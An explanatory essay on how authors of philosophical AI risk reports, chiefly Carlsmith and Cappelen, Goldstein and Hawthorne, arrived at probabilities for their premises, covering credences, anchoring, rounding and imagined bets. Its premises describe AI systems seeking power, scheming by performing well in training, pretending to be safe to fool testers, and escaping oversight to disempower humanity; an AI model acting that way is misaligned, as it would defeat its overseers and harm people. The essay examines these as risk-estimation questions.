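# How authors of philosophical AI risk reports arrived at the probabilities for their premises

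## The reports and the numbers in them

Some philosophical reports on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that advanced AI systems could do lasting harm to humanity, then state as a percentage how likely the author thinks this is. The author can estimate the probability of the conclusion directly, or split the argument into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. Either way, the percentage is an opinion, because there is no large set of past cases from which to calculate how often developing advanced AI ends badly. To judge how much to trust the percentage, readers need to know how the author arrived at it.

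Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote one report of each kind.

### Credences, alone and in a chain

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 100%. Carlsmith uses "probability" in this sense. He explained in a footnote to an earlier study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), that his probabilities are subjective levels of confidence, as opposed to claims about objective frequencies, statistics or "propensities" (physical tendencies of an object, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six). He refers readers to that footnote in both of his later reports on AI risk.

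In the 2020 study, for example, Carlsmith thought it unlikely (under 10%) that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations per second to do what the human brain does. How many operations it needs is a factual question, and the 10% measures how sure Carlsmith was about the answer after reading the literature and talking to more than 30 experts. Another person could read the same papers, talk to the same experts and arrive at 30% without making an arithmetic mistake.

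A conditional credence is a person's confidence in one claim, assuming that another is true. Suppose a commuter is 10% confident that tomorrow's train won't run, and 90% confident that she will miss her meeting if it doesn't. We can infer almost nothing from the 90% alone about whether she expects to miss the meeting. Her credence that the train won't run and she will miss the meeting is 10% times 90%, or 9%.

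The same rule covers longer chains. For three claims A, B and C, the credence that all of them are true is the credence in A, times the credence in B given A, times the credence in C given both A and B. Each conditional credence already takes the earlier claims into account, so the claims need not be independent. But the person giving the credences must imagine that the earlier claims are true before giving the next number, and Carlsmith (2021) acknowledges in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that this may be difficult. Below, a "premise credence" is the credence an author gives to one step of an argument, usually on the assumption that the earlier steps are true.

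### The power-seeking report and its purpose

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (the power-seeking report) as part of his job at Open Philanthropy, and it became public in April 2021. His Open Philanthropy staff page, *Joe Carlsmith*, lists him as a senior research analyst in "Worldview Investigations" with a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how much weight to give advanced AI when deciding which causes to fund.

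Carlsmith described the team's task in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written when he left for the AI company in late 2025. The team was to investigate and write down the key beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes, above all its beliefs about AI. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and he places both of his AI risk reports under "AI bad". The team wanted a thoughtful outsider with no trust in Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers to be able to follow the reasoning and then either accept it or point to where it went wrong. Its model was the charity evaluator GiveWell, which publishes its workings on questions such as the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets. Carlsmith adds that the team expected most of its audience never to read the work in that way, but thought the option should exist.

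This purpose partly explains why the power-seeking report has a number for every step. An outsider who sees six numbers can say that the third is too low, rather than only agreeing or disagreeing with a final "5%". Carlsmith similarly says he prefers a rough number to a phrase like "significant risk" because it conveys his best guess and makes disagreement more productive. He also states that the views are his own, so the numbers are one employee's credences, not an official Open Philanthropy estimate.

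After an introduction, Carlsmith's report discusses the six premises in order, with a section on each: when the technology might arrive, who would want to build it, how hard it would be to make safe, whether people would deploy it anyway, whether they could correct the damage, and whether failure would amount to a catastrophe. Carlsmith says at the start that he focuses on the second to fifth premises and discusses the first and last only briefly. He gives his overall estimate early, and the other numbers in a final section that starts on page 47.

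### The six premises

The argument concerns a particular kind of AI, which Carlsmith calls an APS system. The letters stand for three properties, and a system needs all of them:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
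- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with represent, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and over the real-world environment.

A chess program beats every human and searches through future moves, but it is not an APS system. Winning at chess gives nobody much power, and the program's model represents nothing outside the game.

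The argument also has a deadline, 2070. Carlsmith chose the date to remind himself that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live long enough to see whether the claims come true. He defines an "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, following the philosopher Toby Ord. Extinction would count, and so would permanent loss of control over the future if that future were then worth far less.

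The table below restates the premises in plainer words. The third column gives Carlsmith's 2021 credences, each assuming that all the premises above it are true. The last column gives the running product of those credences.

| | By 2070: | Credence, given the premises above | Credence in all premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
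| 2 | There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
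| 5 | Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

In the second premise, "incentives" to build an AI that plans and understands power can exist even if nobody wants those features. Carlsmith gives the example of flammable tables. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. Similarly, a company might build an APS system because no other system can do the job.

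The third premise compares the difficulty of building safe systems with that of building unsafe ones that still look worth deploying. It can be false because safe systems turn out to be manageable to build, or because testing exposes the unsafe ones so plainly that they no longer look worth deploying. Carlsmith's 60% for "false" covers both of these good outcomes, without showing how much of it belongs to each.

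The fourth premise concerns damage on the scale of a trillion dollars (in 2021 money), which Carlsmith puts at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The fifth premise assumes that AI systems nobody could control have already caused damage of that size. Someone who finds the whole story far-fetched could still accept his 40% for this premise, because it is an estimate of what would happen next if things had already gone that badly. The sixth premise has the highest probability in the table, 95%, but is the least informative about how worried Carlsmith is. It covers only disempowerment that people did not intend, so it excludes a future in which humanity knowingly decides to share power with AI systems.

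Multiplying the six credences gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounds this to about 5% by 2070, a figure he later raised to more than 10%. The product is his credence that all six premises are true. He treats it as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because power-seeking AI could also cause one if a premise were false, for example if researchers built APS systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to do so. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

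A product of six numbers is sensitive to all of them. If a reader changes only the third credence, from 40% to 80%, the answer doubles to about 10%. Smaller changes also compound, so raising each of the first five credences by ten percentage points gives about 12%, more than twice Carlsmith's figure. I doubt that many people could say with confidence whether their credence in the second premise is 80% or 90%. If the procedure behind each number is too imprecise to distinguish such values, the imprecision in all six carries over into the 5%, however exact the multiplication is.

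### The scheming report

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. He gives one probability for the conclusion, about 25% under conditions he specifies, and none for the steps of the argument.

### Ways of producing a number, and the evidence for them

Elicitation is the general name for any procedure that turns a person's opinion into a stated number. The person may carry it out alone, at a desk, or an interviewer may lead them through it. Four practices come up in connection with reports like these:

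- A gut estimate is a number that someone reaches by weighing the considerations in their head, without a calculation or a model.
- An imagined bet is a hypothetical choice between a prize that depends on the claim and a prize that depends on a known chance, such as drawing a red ball from an urn with 65 red balls in every hundred.
- A reference class is a set of past cases whose frequency serves as an estimate for a new case.
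- A surprise test checks a credence by asking how surprised one would be if the claim turned out true, or false.

The methods for estimating a probability can overlap. Someone might start from a reference class, adjust the estimate by gut feeling, and then ask whether the result would surprise them. A reference class gives other people a list of cases to look up and argue about, whereas a gut estimate may give them only the number.

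Most of the evidence for how the probabilities were chosen is in the authors' own words. Some of it is in the main text, where Carlsmith follows his probability for each premise with a few sentences of explanation. These sentences show which considerations he had in mind, but they do not by themselves show how he got from those considerations to 40% rather than 30% or 50%. A reader can easily assume a method that he never claimed to use.

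Authors are sometimes more candid in footnotes than in the main text. Carlsmith, for example, says in a footnote that his number for scheming came from his gut. In the acknowledgements of the power-seeking report, he thanks more than twenty people for input on earlier stages of the project, including several well-known AI risk researchers, but he does not say there whether any of them led him to change a number.

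The remaining evidence comes from replies to critics. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the power-seeking report, and Carlsmith answered many of their points in writing. One reviewer was Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (Soares 2021) contains his remarks with Carlsmith's replies inline. An exchange like this can bring out reasoning that the report left unstated, because a critic asks questions the author did not think to ask. But the author replies after he has already given the number, so a reply shows how he defends the credence when challenged, which may not be how he arrived at it.

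Carlsmith documented his research much more fully in the 2020 study of the brain. He published notes of his conversations with experts, with their approval, and used the endnotes to describe his research process in more detail than academic papers usually do. Even so, he says that his conclusions there came from his own subjective synthesis of the evidence. Documenting everything that went into a judgement doesn't necessarily record how the author reached it. So if Carlsmith does not mention using a bet or a reference class for a particular number, he may still have used one privately, but nobody else can say that he did.

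## How an author moved from arguments to a number for each premise

At the end of the power-seeking report, Carlsmith returns to his six premises and assigns a credence to each. He introduces each credence with "I'm going to say" and then gives his reasons. He decided on these six numbers himself. When he multiplies them together, which is a calculation anyone can repeat, he changes the wording to "we get".

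His explanations run from a single sentence for the sixth premise to five paragraphs for the third.

### The reasons for each credence

Carlsmith gives a 65% probability to the first premise, that APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. This estimate comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not discuss in the report, and he invites readers with a different forecast to substitute their own. He does not describe the 35% of cases in which the premise is false.

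He assigns 80% to the second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. His main reason is that planning and strategic awareness seem either necessary or very helpful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. He also gives "some weight" to the possibility that the available techniques will push developers towards such systems, or that these properties will appear as by-products of making AI more sophisticated.

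He explains the other 20% by saying that planning and strategic awareness may turn out less useful than they look, even for tasks that seem to require them, and that he is wary of his own intuitions that "of course task X requires Y". Perhaps a collection of narrow, specialised systems could do these tasks without amounting to an APS system, or neural networks could do them without planning in the relevant sense.

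Carlsmith gives 40% to the third premise, that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would be safe in every possible situation, especially with current machine learning, in which developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour without directly controlling the systems' objectives. But to count as safe under the premise, a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually meets, and he finds it much harder to think about how difficult that would be. Training strongly against any power-seeking that developers can observe might help a lot.

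An unsafe system must also look good enough to deploy. It might do so by pretending to be safe, but Carlsmith considers this a fairly specific behaviour, since the system would have to care about being deployed, stand to gain enough from it, and fool people watching for deception. He expects ordinary testing to expose many of the unsafe systems that don't pretend, and he expects regulation, liability and fear of personal harm to make decision-makers cautious. But decision-makers might overrate their ability to control a very profitable system, or release one they knew to be risky because competitors were doing the same.

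For the fourth premise, that deployed systems will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, he says 65%. Once he assumes the second and third premises, he says, the probability "goes up a lot", because people are then probably building unsafe systems that some of them find tempting to use. He does not say what it goes up from. The 35% for "false" has three sources:

- He expects a good number of smaller failures first, and people might respond to them adequately.
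- The systems might lack the capabilities or the long-term goals to do so much harm.
- Companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a mistake that expensive.

He weighs these against the large number of actors, some much less careful than others, and his pessimism about international coordination, for which he cites climate change.

Carlsmith gives a much shorter explanation for the fifth premise, that the power-seeking will go on to disempower nearly all of humanity. He says a trillion dollars of damage is very different from the loss of all human control, particularly if AI capabilities grow slowly. But he describes a world that has already suffered that much damage as "looking dire". People might still get the problem under control, though he calls this "far from certain", and he gives the premise a probability of 40%.

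The sixth premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gives it 95% and adds, "I haven't thought about this one very much". An earlier section of his report mentions some ways the premise could be false. AI systems might converge on good objectives as they became more intelligent, or they might create a future in which they themselves were very happy. He rejects one argument for convergence and calls others more complicated, but doesn't pursue them. He does not say which of these possibilities make up the remaining 5%.

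So the credence furthest from 50% is also the one he had thought about least. This is understandable, since a claim can seem obvious without much thought, and an error here would not change the answer much. Replacing 95% with 80% lowers the final figure from 5.1% to 4.3%. But a reader who sees only the list of six numbers can't tell that one of them has five paragraphs of argument behind it and another has a sentence.

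### What the reasons leave undecided

Carlsmith gives no rule for turning these considerations into a percentage. He could have given the second premise 70% and changed only the "20%" in his explanation to "30%", but the same explanation would not have supported a probability as low as 20%, because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful. His reasons narrow the probability to a range, and he doesn't say why he chose one number in that range over another.

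The arguments about the third premise fit a wider range of probabilities. Someone could write the same five paragraphs and conclude with 25% or 55%. With the other credences unchanged, the final figure would be 3.2% or 7.1%.

A rule for turning arguments into a probability would need to give each consideration a weight. An author could start with a figure, state how many percentage points each consideration adds or removes, and let readers redo the sum. Or he could divide up the remaining probability, for instance by assigning 12 of the 20 points to the scenario with many specialised systems. Carlsmith does neither. Weights might not have helped much, because each would have been another judgement in need of a rule, but they would have shown readers which consideration mattered most to him.

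Carlsmith says that he also tried to "hazily incorporate" into his credences some general doubts that do not appear under any premise, including the concern that the people he talks to most about these issues tend to be worried about them already. He does not say which credences he changed or by how much. He calls the one or two percentage points that he would add for scenarios outside the six premises "especially unprincipled", which suggests that he considered the other numbers somewhat unprincipled too.

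Carlsmith's credences for the second to sixth premises appear to be gut estimates, since he reports no calculation or model that produced them. He calls them rough and subjective, and uses the word "gut" only for his later estimate about scheming.

### Influences the author may not notice

People who choose numbers in this way may not know everything that influenced them. Psychologists call one such influence anchoring. Someone who has just considered a number tends to give an estimate closer to it, even if the number is irrelevant.

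The psychologist Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of the United Nations than the number it landed on. Then they asked for the exact percentage. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen 65.

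Most people have never thought about that percentage, so Plous tested whether anchoring would also affect a question they cared about, the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he gave versions of a survey to more than 2,000 people. One group first said whether the chance was greater or less than 1%. A second group did the same with 90%, or 99% in one version, and a third saw no figure. Everyone then gave a best estimate.

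Compared with the third group, people who had seen 1% gave lower estimates and people who had seen 90% or 99% gave higher ones. The effect did not seem to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how much they worried about nuclear war. This survey is closer to Carlsmith's problem than the wheel experiment is, because it concerns an unprecedented catastrophe with no frequency to look up.

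Anchoring also affects experts. In a 1987 study that Plous also describes, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale let estate agents spend twenty minutes looking around a house in Tucson, Arizona, which had an official appraisal of $135,000. The agents received ten-page information packs that were identical except for the listing price. Those who saw a listing price of $119,900 valued the house at about $114,000 on average, while those who saw $149,900 valued it at about $129,000. Only one agent in ten mentioned the listing price when asked for the three most important considerations behind their valuation.

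That last result matters most for reading Carlsmith, because his explanations, like the agents', are self-reports, which can be sincere and still leave something out. He had plenty of opportunity to hear other people's figures, since he says his first credence draws on expert opinion, but nothing he wrote shows that they influenced his own. Northcraft and Neale could detect anchoring only because they compared groups of agents who had seen different prices. No such comparison is possible with a single author, so nobody can measure how much any anchor affected his figures.

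### Round numbers and fine distinctions

All six of Carlsmith's credences are multiples of five, and three of them are multiples of ten. People often choose round numbers like these. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Participants could enter any percentage, but 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and 25% were other multiples of five.

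Rounding alone has a limited effect on the result. If Carlsmith had more exact credences in mind and rounded each to the nearest five percentage points, the unrounded product would be between 3.9% and 6.6%. But he may not have had anything more exact in mind, and the difference between 60% and 65% may not mean much when the number comes from judgement. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal doubted that even larger differences mean much. Friedman and colleagues quote him asking how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

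They tested the doubt by making forecasts less precise and checking whether this made them less accurate. They mainly measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 (0.4 squared) if the event happens and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if it doesn't. To make the forecasts less precise, they divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, for example, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. If the difference between them had been noise, merging them would not have made the forecasts less accurate.

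Rounding made forecasts less accurate, especially those of better forecasters. The table gives the median increase in Brier score, a measure of error, that Friedman and colleagues found.

| | Two bins | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| Untrained people working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |

So judgement can support finer distinctions than "likely" and "unlikely". To estimate how fine, Friedman and colleagues found the smallest number of bins for each person at which rounding no longer did statistically detectable harm. The average for superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, was 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. In the simplest of their statistical models, the estimate for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster is only 3.6 bins. The test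 is deliberately conservative, so both figures may be too low. Still, they give little support for treating 60% and 65% as different answers, and they cast doubt on much larger differences for an ordinary forecaster.

Forecasting was also easier in the tournament than in Carlsmith's report. Participants forecast an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that their data cannot describe forecasts several years ahead. The organisers also wrote each question precisely enough to judge the outcome afterwards, whereas Carlsmith says his premises are not precise enough to count as forecasts in that sense. If superforecasters can reliably use about eleven levels of probability for events a few months away, it would be surprising if anyone could use more for events decades away.

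### Numbers for imaginary people

An author who doubts that one set of numbers deserves much trust can show several. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, do this with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the three philosophers describe two ways for each to fail:

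- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues treat these four as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. To find the chance that all four fail, they multiply conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith does, but they first get each one by subtracting from one the chance that the layer works.

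The abstract mentions "rough estimates of P(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The paper gives these estimates for imaginary people, using their credences and not the philosophers' own. The middle columns below give each character's probability that a layer works, assuming that the earlier layers have failed.

| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
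|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These values are illustrative. Cappelen and colleagues don't say that any row is their own view, and they use the spread to show how modest-looking disagreements about each layer compound. Their own claim is that the probability of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%", and they reject the strong optimist's row as inappropriate. They argue that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to keep the probability of destruction under 5%. They think the difficulties they raise for each layer make such confidence hard to justify.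 Setting a lower limit still takes judgement, but it demands less precision than choosing a single value.

Cappelen and colleagues' 5% does not corroborate Carlsmith's 5%. Their estimate covers a few thousand years, while his stops at 2070. It also includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a future in which AI systems hold political control and leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

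The table omits one character, a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each of the four layers a 5% to 25% chance of success. Cappelen and colleagues report that the probability of destruction is then between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, the chance that all four layers fail if each fails 75% of the time. A reader can find this error by redoing the arithmetic, but that doesn't show whether 25% was the right estimate.

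### For and against gut estimates

The main argument for gut estimates is that an author can use evidence no model covers. Carlsmith's third premise depends on how machine learning develops, whether AI systems learn to deceive their testers, what regulators do and how much risk companies will accept under competition. Nobody has a model of all these factors, and someone who modelled only the measurable ones would still have to judge how much the rest mattered or leave them out. Superforecasters seem to work similarly to Carlsmith. Friedman and colleagues describe them as flexible and ad hoc, drawing on varied inputs instead of one theory, and their forecasts were unusually accurate.

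An author who refuses to give a number still makes a judgement. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. The Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean good odds. As far as the story shows, the 30% was also a gut estimate, but it would have been more useful to Kennedy than the phrase.

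The objection is that nobody else can retrace the step from reasons to number. A reader could agree with everything Carlsmith writes about the third premise and still arrive at 70%, and neither could point to a mistake in the other's reasoning. An older objection, which Friedman and colleagues trace to John Stuart Mill, is that probabilities have no real value unless they come from large amounts of reliable data. The tournament is good evidence against Mill for questions that close within months. But the organisers could identify superforecasters because they had hundreds of outcomes to score forecasts against. Carlsmith's credences have no such record, so his readers have to rely on the quality of his reasons.

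Carlsmith's reasons are easier to challenge where he describes what would make a premise false. For example, a critic who showed that collections of specialised systems will never do the work of an APS system would have grounds for raising the 80% on the second premise. The 95% on the sixth premise is harder to challenge because he does not say what the other 5% represents.

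## Imagined bets and what they fix

Carlsmith may have arrived at 40% for a premise by gut estimate. To explain what the 40% means, he relies on footnote 4 of his 2020 study of the brain, where he explains credences through a choice between two prizes.

### Footnote 4

In the footnote, Carlsmith writes that "one way of defining these credences is via preferences over lotteries", where a lottery pays a prize in some circumstances and not in others. For example, he thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are enough to match human performance. On this definition, that means he would rather have a lottery that pays $10,000 if the claim is true than one that pays $10,000 if it is false.

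He adds that readers should be sceptical of his answer only to the extent that they are confident it is false. Someone who disagrees with him should prefer the second prize. Being dissatisfied with the evidence doesn't count as disagreement, since he is dissatisfied with it too. Disliking gambling doesn't count either, because he is offering a free chance at $10,000 and asks why anyone would turn it down. This is a good reply to readers who say that nobody can know, because they can still choose a prize, and their choice shows whether they lean towards his answer.

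Carlsmith's footnote defines credences by preferences between lotteries, but he offers this more as a gesture at a way of soliciting credences than as "an endorsed definition". He calls it useful but not "fully satisfactory", because it turns a probabilistic claim about the world into a true-or-false claim about his own betting behaviour. It also leaves unclear exactly which bets he would have to accept and how consistent his betting would have to be.

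The $10,000 choice shows only whether a credence is above or below 50%, so it cannot distinguish Carlsmith's 65% for one premise from his 80% for another. To tell them apart, one of the prizes must have a known, adjustable chance of being won. The footnote does not describe this version. Carlsmith refers readers to a blog post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch for a more informal discussion, and *Credence*, a post on Critch's website, explains the adjustable version.

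### Adjusting the chance

In *Credence*, "I'm 90% sure that Joe is at the party" means roughly that the speaker would rather bet on Joe than on a roulette wheel that wins 89% of the time, but would rather bet on a wheel that wins 91% of the time than on Joe. To find an unknown credence, she starts with a low chance and raises it until her preference changes. For Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, the steps would be:

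1. Imagine a $100 prize that pays out if the premise is true.
2. Imagine the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 51 of them red.
3. Choose between the two. Anyone who chooses the premise has a credence above 51%.
4. Replace other balls with red ones until the urn becomes the better choice. If that happens at about 65 red balls, the credence is about 65%.

Both options offer the same prize, so the bettor's wealth should not affect her answer. Wealth would matter if she were asked how much she would stake, because a poor or cautious person might stake less than a rich one with the same belief. For people who find betting embarrassing or immoral, the post suggests imagining that nobody will know about the bet, or that the winnings will go to charity.

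The procedure can't make an opinion more precise than it was. Someone might clearly prefer betting on the premise when the urn has 50 red balls and betting on the urn when it has 80, with no preference in between. The post recommends giving a range in such cases. Anchoring could also affect the result, since a person who starts at 51 red balls and works up may stop at a lower number than one who starts at 99 and works down.

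Many people also prefer known chances to unknown ones. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described this in 1961 with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. These people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. They can't consistently think that red and black are both less than 50% likely in the second urn, so their choices must reflect something besides their credences.

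A person with this preference might switch to the urn at 55 red balls when betting on the first premise, and at 25 when betting against it. These numbers add up to 80, but credences in a claim and its opposite should add up to 100%. An interviewer could detect the problem by running the procedure in both directions. Carlsmith's $10,000 choice avoids the problem because both prizes depend on the same unknown fact.

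Measuring belief through bets is a much older idea than these reports. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that the established method was to propose a bet and see the lowest odds a person would accept. He thought this was fundamentally sound but inexact, partly because people value extra money less as they get richer and some are unusually keen or reluctant to bet. He replaced it with a method based on preferences between outcomes of any kind.

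In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as a price. Someone with a credence of 65% would buy or sell for $65 a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), built his theory on choices between acts. A person considers one event more probable than another if she would rather get a given prize when the first happens than when the second does. Carlsmith's $10,000 choice is closest to Savage's version.

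### Bets with refunds

Five of Carlsmith's six credences are conditional, so they need a different kind of bet. De Finetti's solution was a bet that is called off if the condition fails. For the fifth premise, that power-seeking AI will go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, the ticket pays $100 if the first five premises are all true and nothing if the first four are true but the fifth is false. If any of the first four is false, the seller refunds the price.

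Carlsmith's 40% means that he values this ticket at $40. Multiplying his credences for the first four premises gives only a 13.52% chance that the bet takes effect.

| Outcome | Chance | Buyer receives | Chance × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the first four premises is false | 86.48% | $40 (refund) | $34.59 |
| First four true, fifth false | 8.11% | $0 | $0 |
| First five all true | 5.41% | $100 | $5.41 |
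| Total | 100% | | $40.00 |

The buyer gets back $40 on average, so $40 is a fair price. It would be fair whether the bet went ahead 1% or 90% of the time, because she breaks even when her money is refunded.

But the refunds also reduce the average loss from a mistake. Someone who paid $50 for a ticket worth $40 would lose an average of $10 if the bet went ahead and nothing if it was refunded. On Carlsmith's numbers, her average loss across both outcomes would be $1.35, so even a real bet would give her little reason to think hard about the fifth premise.

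Refunded bets do explain why the credences have to multiply. Suppose a woman will buy or sell any of these tickets, or part of one, at the price she thinks fair:

- $13.52 for a ticket that pays $100 if the first four premises are true
- $40 for the refunded ticket on the fifth
- $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if all five are true

The last price should be $5.41 by multiplication, not $10. An opponent can therefore gain $4.59 whatever happens by selling her the $10 ticket, buying the refunded ticket from her for $40, and buying two-fifths of the first ticket from her for $5.41. If any of the first four premises is false, the opponent gets the $40 back and keeps $10 minus $5.41. If the first four are true and the fifth is false, the opponent loses the $40 but collects $40 on the share of the first ticket. If all five are true, the opponent still collects $40 on that share, and the two $100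 payments cancel out.

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The Dutch book argument limits how a person's credences can fit together, but doesn't determine what each one should be. Someone who gave the fifth premise 70% instead of 40%, and multiplied correctly, would be just as safe from a guaranteed loss.

### Claims that nobody can settle

Somebody has to decide whether the claim was true before a ticket can pay, and this is already difficult in the brain example. A working system could show that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are enough, but failed attempts could never prove that they aren't, because someone might still write better software.

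Several of the AI premises are harder to settle. The third is that safe systems will be "much harder" to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy, and people could disagree about what counts as much harder even with all the facts. The fifth requires permanent disempowerment, but nobody in 2070 could be sure it was permanent. The sixth depends partly on what makes a future valuable. Carlsmith says his premises are too imprecise for prediction markets, where people trade contracts on an outcome.

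Because the bet is imaginary, its judge can be imagined to know everything that will ever happen. That judge could decide whether the disempowerment was permanent, but would still need to know what "much harder" meant. Suppose two engineers expect exactly the same future and are certain that safe systems will cost twice as much to build, but only one of them counts that as much harder. She would pay nearly $100 for a ticket on the third premise, and he would pay almost nothing.

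Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, but he says one person can keep to her own interpretation while forming a view. An imagined bet can therefore give meaning to his 40% for the third premise without making it comparable with someone else's 70%. More exact wording would help, but he warns that it could also exclude scenarios that matter. He thinks the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous.

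### Prizes after a catastrophe

Another problem with a ticket on catastrophe is that the winner may have no use for the money. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that a prize's value depends on the state of the world in which it is received. The problem hardly affects Carlsmith's original example, because $10,000 buys the same things whether or not 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are enough to match the brain. But he then refers readers to that example to explain what his credences about human disempowerment mean, and there the problem is severe.

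A short calculation shows how far it can distort the answer. Suppose a woman knows that the first four premises are true and has a credence *p* in the fifth. Let *v* be the value of the prize to her after humanity's disempowerment, as a fraction of its value otherwise. Her ticket on the fifth premise is then worth *p* × *v*. A ticket on an urn with a chance *q* of winning is worth *q* × (*p* × *v* + 1 − *p*), because she could win it in either kind of future. She is indifferent between the two when:

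*q* = *pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*)

If her credence is 40% and the prize would keep its full value after disempowerment, she switches to the urn at 40 red balls in a hundred, which matches her credence. If the prize would be worth half as much, she switches at 25. If it would be worth a tenth as much, she switches at about 6, and if it would be worth nothing, she prefers the urn as soon as it contains one red ball. When she switches at about 6, an observer can't tell from that choice alone whether she is 40% confident and expects the money to be nearly useless, or 6% confident and expects it to keep its value.

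In an imagined bet, the all-knowing judge could pay out today, decades before any catastrophe. Real bets have no such judge, so in 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, agreed on a bet with payment in advance. Caplan, the sceptic, paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This gives Yudkowsky time to spend the $100 even if the world does end.

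Paying in advance means that money changes hands only while people can use it, but it also turns the bet into a loan. Returning $200 for $100 after 13 years is the same as paying interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could earn nothing above inflation on the $100, he would need a credence of at least 50% in the end of the world to break even. If he could earn 5% a year above inflation, he would have about $189 by 2030 and would need a credence of only about 6%. Someone who badly needed cash might accept the same terms without any fear of AI.

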